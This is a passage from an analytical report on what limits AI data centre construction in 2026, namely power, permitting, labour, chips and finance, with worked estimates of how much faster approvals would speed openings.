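These cases can disprove simple claims more easily than they can measure the effect of a reform. Ireland shows that planning permission does not guarantee a working data centre, and China shows that fast permits and plentiful power don't guarantee one either. But we can't estimate from either case how many months a faster permit would save in Virginia or Texas.

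If a zone succeeded, it would be hard to tell whether its status was the cause, because governments choose promising places. Culham, for example, had unusually good access to power after an experimental fusion reactor closed there. If it fills with data centres, its old grid connection may be a bigger reason than its new status. A better test would compare the British zones with similar areas that applied and were turned down, but Britain does not yet publish planning data in a form that makes this easy.

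Electricity prices also differ between countries. A 100 MW data centre that runs constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so a price difference of £10 per megawatt-hour changes its annual bill by almost £9 million. British industrial electricity is expensive by international standards, and the government has promised price support for data centres in places where they help the grid. If building speeds up afterwards, it will be hard to separate the effect of cheaper power from that of faster planning.

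### Skilled workers outside the United States

Shortages of electricians and plumbers are common in Europe too. The European Labour Authority's reports regularly list both among the occupations that many countries find hard to fill. The reports rely mainly on what national employment services say, so they have some of the same weaknesses as American employers' complaints.

In Britain, Data Centre Review lists construction capacity among the causes of slow delivery, and the Covenant calls for developers to pay for apprenticeships. At the earlier rough estimate of 2,500 to 10,000 electrician-years per gigawatt, building 6 GW would take 15,000 to 60,000 electrician-years, or 3,750 to 15,000 electricians working continuously for four years. Some of that capacity already exists, which reduces the total, but Britain has far fewer electricians than the United States and also needs them for its grid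 upgrades.

The Gulf states can bring in large numbers of foreign workers quickly. Migrants do most of the construction work in the Emirates, where they are not allowed to form unions or strike. This probably helps projects there finish sooner, but Britain and the United States could not gain the same advantage by reforming permits.

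## Which constraint sets the pace now, and what would faster approvals add?

In late 2026, waiting for electricity seemed to hold up more American data centres than waiting for permits, and late equipment and scarce workers were delaying many sites that already had power. Approvals still determined when some sites could open, especially those that burn gas to make their own electricity. Any estimate of what faster approvals would add depends on how many projects are late and why, and analysts disagree about both.

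### How many projects are late?

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 per cent of the large data centres due to open that year would be delayed. It had counted about 140 of them worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW. About 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced (Sightline Climate, 2026). The firm blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity (Latitude Media, 2026).

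Sightline predicts less delayed capacity than its construction records imply. It puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months, so a site where work had not started by late February would be very unlikely to open by December. By that reasoning, about 69 per cent of the capacity would be late. Sightline may have allowed for construction missing from its records.

A project is late if it misses its announced date, so the share of late projects can rise even while companies build more than ever. The 16 GW was nearly three times what companies built in 2025, so if half of it slipped, the remaining 8 GW would still exceed the 2025 total by a third or more. But some "delayed" projects will never open. Olivia Wang, who worked on the estimate, said a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*).

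Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, credits the same estimate to a firm called Currence, but the main figures match Sightline's from five months earlier, so it doesn't count as a second, independent estimate.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a rival forecast, thinks the estimate is badly wrong. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline's list includes many early-stage projects from inexperienced developers, which were never likely to open in 2026. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in Texas that year, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW as due. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of the capacity that the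 largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months.

That stability is less impressive than it sounds, because SemiAnalysis leaves speculative projects out of its near-term forecast, so their failure doesn't change it. SemiAnalysis also objects to Sightline's 5 GW figure on the grounds that two cloud companies alone have more than that under construction. But Sightline counts only capacity due in 2026, while SemiAnalysis seems to include sites that will open later. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that more than 23 GW was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, across all opening dates. In June 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) put the figure for the Americas alone at 25.3 GW. Sightline's work is therefore a better guide to what happens to announced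 projects, and SemiAnalysis's to how much capacity will open.

Delays are also normal. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) found that about 72 per cent of data centres scheduled for the following four quarters have historically opened on time, so the low end of Sightline's range is only slightly worse than usual.

Serious projects slip too. On 16 April 2026 the Financial Times reported, using satellite images analysed by the data firm SynMax, that almost 40 per cent of American projects due that year were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. It was due in the second half of the year, but by early April builders had cleared land for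 six of the ten buildings and visibly started on one. Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipefitters. OpenAI and Oracle both said their sites were on schedule.

### How 2026 has turned out

No full count for 2026 existed in early December. According to Goldman Sachs, companies opened 2.2 GW of capacity in the United States in the first quarter, close to the quarterly average for 2025, when they opened 8.5 GW over the year. In May, Goldman projected another 11.5 GW for the rest of 2026, even after allowing for delays. That would bring the total to about 13.7 GW, nearly the same as the 13.6 GW on developers' schedules, so the projection seems to leave little room for delay. To reach it, companies would have to open capacity about 1.7 times as fast as in the first quarter.

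SynMax expected less. Nearly 600 American projects with more than 30 GW had at some point been scheduled to open in 2026, but by April the firm thought only about 200, with 10 GW, were likely to open that year. It put the 2025 total at about 11 GW, higher than Goldman's figure, so by its count 2026 might bring no growth.

In October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had contracted for (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of those contracts have moved to the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). The cut is less than 3 per cent of Microsoft's planned spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, although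 higher prices account for some of the increase.

### What build times leave out

Construction is getting faster once it starts. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to track 138 American projects due in 2025, totalling 9 GW. The median project opened five months sooner than older planning models assumed, and the biggest campuses took no longer than smaller sites. SynMax attributes the speed to standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures. Meta, for instance, installed chips in large fabric tents while the concrete for the permanent buildings was still curing. SynMax excluded the tents and the most extreme delays from its median.

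Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of capacity. The first halls can be running long before then. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if evidence of power and cooling equipment takes longer to appear.

The work inside a building is harder to see from above, and it can take longer than the shell. At a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months. The walls went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling work was slow. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50 MW building in Vineland, apparently on the same campus, after the building's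 reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units covering the roof were all cold.

Like VerWey's figures for chip fabs, these build times start when work on the site begins, usually after the main approvals. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre. If construction takes 18 months of that, more than half the time has passed before the period that either data set measures.

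These data sets also leave out every project that never broke ground, which introduces survivorship bias. Suppose developers propose 100 sites, officials refuse 40, and the other 60 each take 18 months to build. A reform then lets 20 of the refused sites go ahead, and these take 24 months each because they are on more difficult land. The average build time rises from 18 months to 19.5, so the reform appears to have slowed construction, even though the country has a third more data centres.

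The bias could be small. Knuhtsen and colleagues say nearly all the projects that local opponents stop are speculative, with no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and that experienced developers quietly move to another county. They also say the moratoria in place by spring 2026 covered places where nobody had an advanced project. But they were writing in June, before New York's statewide pause and the November elections, and Sightline's Wang already called community resistance "a true material driver of attrition". To settle the question, researchers would have to follow a group of projects from their first application, including those that fail.

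### Why surveys blame both energy and permitting

Developers know about projects that were never built, so a survey can capture some of what satellites miss. In October 2025, the law firm Foley & Lardner, which advises on permits, asked 105 people in the American industry to name up to three of the greatest obstacles to building data centres (Farris, Conrad and colleagues, 2026, *Foley 2026 Data Center Development Report*).

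| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Energy availability and backup supply | 48% |
| Supply chain problems | 38% |
| Construction costs | 36% |
| Availability of workers | 31% |
| Permitting | 26% |
| Zoning | 17% |
| Community opposition | 8% |
| Finance | 6% |

Yet 48 per cent of the survey's respondents said deals most often break down or stall at the regulation and permitting stage. Both answers can be right, because a refused permit ends a project, while a power shortage usually delays it. If a county refuses four of ten projects in month 9, and the other six get their permits but wait until month 36 for grid power, most of the failures happen at the permitting stage even though most of the waiting is for electricity.

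The wording of the second question also matters, since it asked about deals that stall because the parties don't work together. That describes a dispute with a county board better than a late transformer delivery. Permitting and power problems also overlap. If a board refuses a site because residents fear higher electricity bills, the developer will record a permitting failure even though the problem began with power.

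The answers also depend on people's jobs. Among the 36 developers, 53 per cent, or about 19, named permitting as a top obstacle. About 27 people named it in the whole survey, so only about one in nine of the equipment suppliers and data centre operators did. Developers see the problem most clearly because they apply for the permits, but they may see less of what goes wrong later.

Opposition has grown since the survey, so the 8 per cent would probably be higher today. By September 2026, opposition and shortages of workers and equipment were threatening even prominent projects backed by large technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). But electricity has not become plentiful. In August, about 600 GW of proposed American data centres were still looking for power, while 183 GW had signed agreements with utilities,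 according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Much of the 600 GW is speculative, but building even the 183 GW would take many years at the 2025 pace.

### Chips, memory and money

Faster approvals would add little computing capacity if there were no chips to put in the buildings. If chips were the binding constraint, finished halls with power would be empty, whereas a shortage of power or buildings would leave companies with chips they couldn't plug in. Microsoft's chief executive described the second situation in 2025, when he named power supply as the main barrier.

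BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found in July 2026 that chipmakers were preparing more than enough production to meet demand (Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*). In the Foley survey, however, 68 per cent of suppliers said AI chips and similar hardware were among the hardest things to source. The survey included only 34 suppliers, and a part can be hard to source without being the last thing a project waits for. Chips probably do not limit the American total now, but they could if power and buildings arrived much faster.

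Memory is scarce enough to raise costs. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026. A rich company can pay more and open its data centres on time, but if memory factories are already producing all they can, its purchase leaves less for others and the industry builds no more in total. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected too little capacity to meet demand in 2026 and 2027. *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by November the company's cloud business had largely sold its big blocks of capacity through 2027. Customers are therefore waiting for computers, but we can't tell from the sales figures whether the shortage is due to memory, power or buildings.

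Finance looks more like a future limit. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and investments, fell by 70 per cent over the year to September 2026 at the four largest spenders, to $62 billion in total. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027. Smaller developers come under financial pressure sooner, because suppliers of on-site power equipment now commonly ask for 10 to 15 per cent of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue. If investors lost confidence, companies would cancel projects that already had permits, and faster approvals would not revive them.

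### What faster approvals would add: three cases

The estimates below assume a reform that halves the time for every federal, state and local approval a site needs. This reform would cover more than BAAJA, which does not change county zoning or state air permits. Months are counted from the developer's first application. Local permits take 9 months and construction takes another 18, so the halls are ready in month 27 without the reform and month 22.5 with it. The durations are round numbers chosen to fit the evidence so far, and none describes a real site.

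**At a site waiting for the grid**, the utility's study takes 12 months, and equipment and construction take another 36. The utility gets any approvals it needs for a short line while it waits for the transformer. The halls are ready 21 months before power arrives in month 48, so the reform saves nothing. If the utility won't begin its study until the county has approved the site, power arrives in month 57 and the reform saves 4.5 months. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the wait for a connection has reached 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Building permits matter even less there.

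At a data centre site with its own gas plant, a full air permit takes 18 months, and builders then need another 24 months to finish the plant. They spend the last 12 of those months installing and testing the turbines. The developer has reserved turbines for delivery in month 18, and a gas pipeline already reaches the site. The data centre opens in month 42, or nine months earlier with the reform, in month 33. If the turbines arrive in month 27, the reform saves only three months, and if they arrive in month 36, it saves no time.

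Perhaps few developers meet the condition about turbines. BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas power for data centres. Only a small share was under construction, and most projects had not named a supplier. The consultancy Deloitte reports that gas plants without contracted equipment are not expected before the 2030s.

**A site that needs a new transmission line.** An interstate line takes ten years, with two for planning, six for approvals and two for construction. The split between planning and approvals is a guess. Halving the approvals saves three years, by far the largest gain of the three, so a line that a company begins planning in 2027 would open in 2034 instead of 2037. Hardly any developer would leave a data centre idle for that long, so the benefit would go mainly to later projects in the region. If the reform halves only a 26-month federal review, it saves at most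 13 months, and it saves nothing if a state review running at the same time takes longer.

| Site | Opens now | Opens with approvals in half the time | Months saved | If the assumptions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the grid | Month 48 | Month 48 | 0 | Up to 4.5 |
| Own gas plant, turbines reserved | Month 42 | Month 33 | 9 | 0 to 9 |
| New interstate line | Month 120 | Month 84 | 36 | 0 to 36 |

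Approvals can delay a gas-powered site by more than nine months if it also needs a pipeline. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that was to run on two gas plants. The applicant sought a separate, less stringent air permit for each plant by promising to keep its nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a major source. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they postponed the decision by three months and ordered a hearing.

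Oracle then dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, FERC opened a full review after the pipeline company failed to get clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Quicker decisions could have saved this project a year or more. But they would not have made the turbines easier to buy, and the original application listed two models "depending on availability for purchase".

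### The next constraint

Oracle eased one constraint by switching to fuel cells, then ran into the next. The same happens in the gas plant example if the turbines arrive in month 27. Each row in the table keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

| Change | Site opens | What now sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 42 | Air permit and plant construction |
| Air permit in 9 months instead of 18 | Month 39 | Turbine delivery |
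| Turbines in month 12 instead of month 27 | Month 33 | Plant construction |
| Plant built in 15 months instead of 24 | Month 27 | The data halls |

Halving the permit time shortens that step by nine months but brings the opening forward by only three. Getting the turbines early would save nothing by itself, because builders would still be waiting for the permit. Together the two changes save nine months. Someone who studied either change alone could conclude that it was nearly worthless.

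The national effect depends on how many sites resemble the gas plant case. Projects that plan to use on-site power, alone or with the grid, make up nearly half of the capacity developers have announced. Suppose the country opens 10 GW a year, half of it at sites with gas plants, and faster approvals save nine months at each of those sites and nothing elsewhere. The average saving would be 4.5 months, so at any given date the country would have about 3.75 GW more than otherwise. If only a fifth of the gas sites had turbines in time to benefit, the gain would be 0.75 GW, or about four weeks of new capacity at that rate.

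Either gain is a fixed head start, because earlier permits alone don't raise the number of gigawatts that utilities, factories and electricians can complete each year. Annual completions would rise only if those limits eased too, or if the reform led to approval of sites that officials would otherwise have refused and that could get power. The calculation leaves out these sites, which could matter more than the months saved, but nobody has measured how many there would be.
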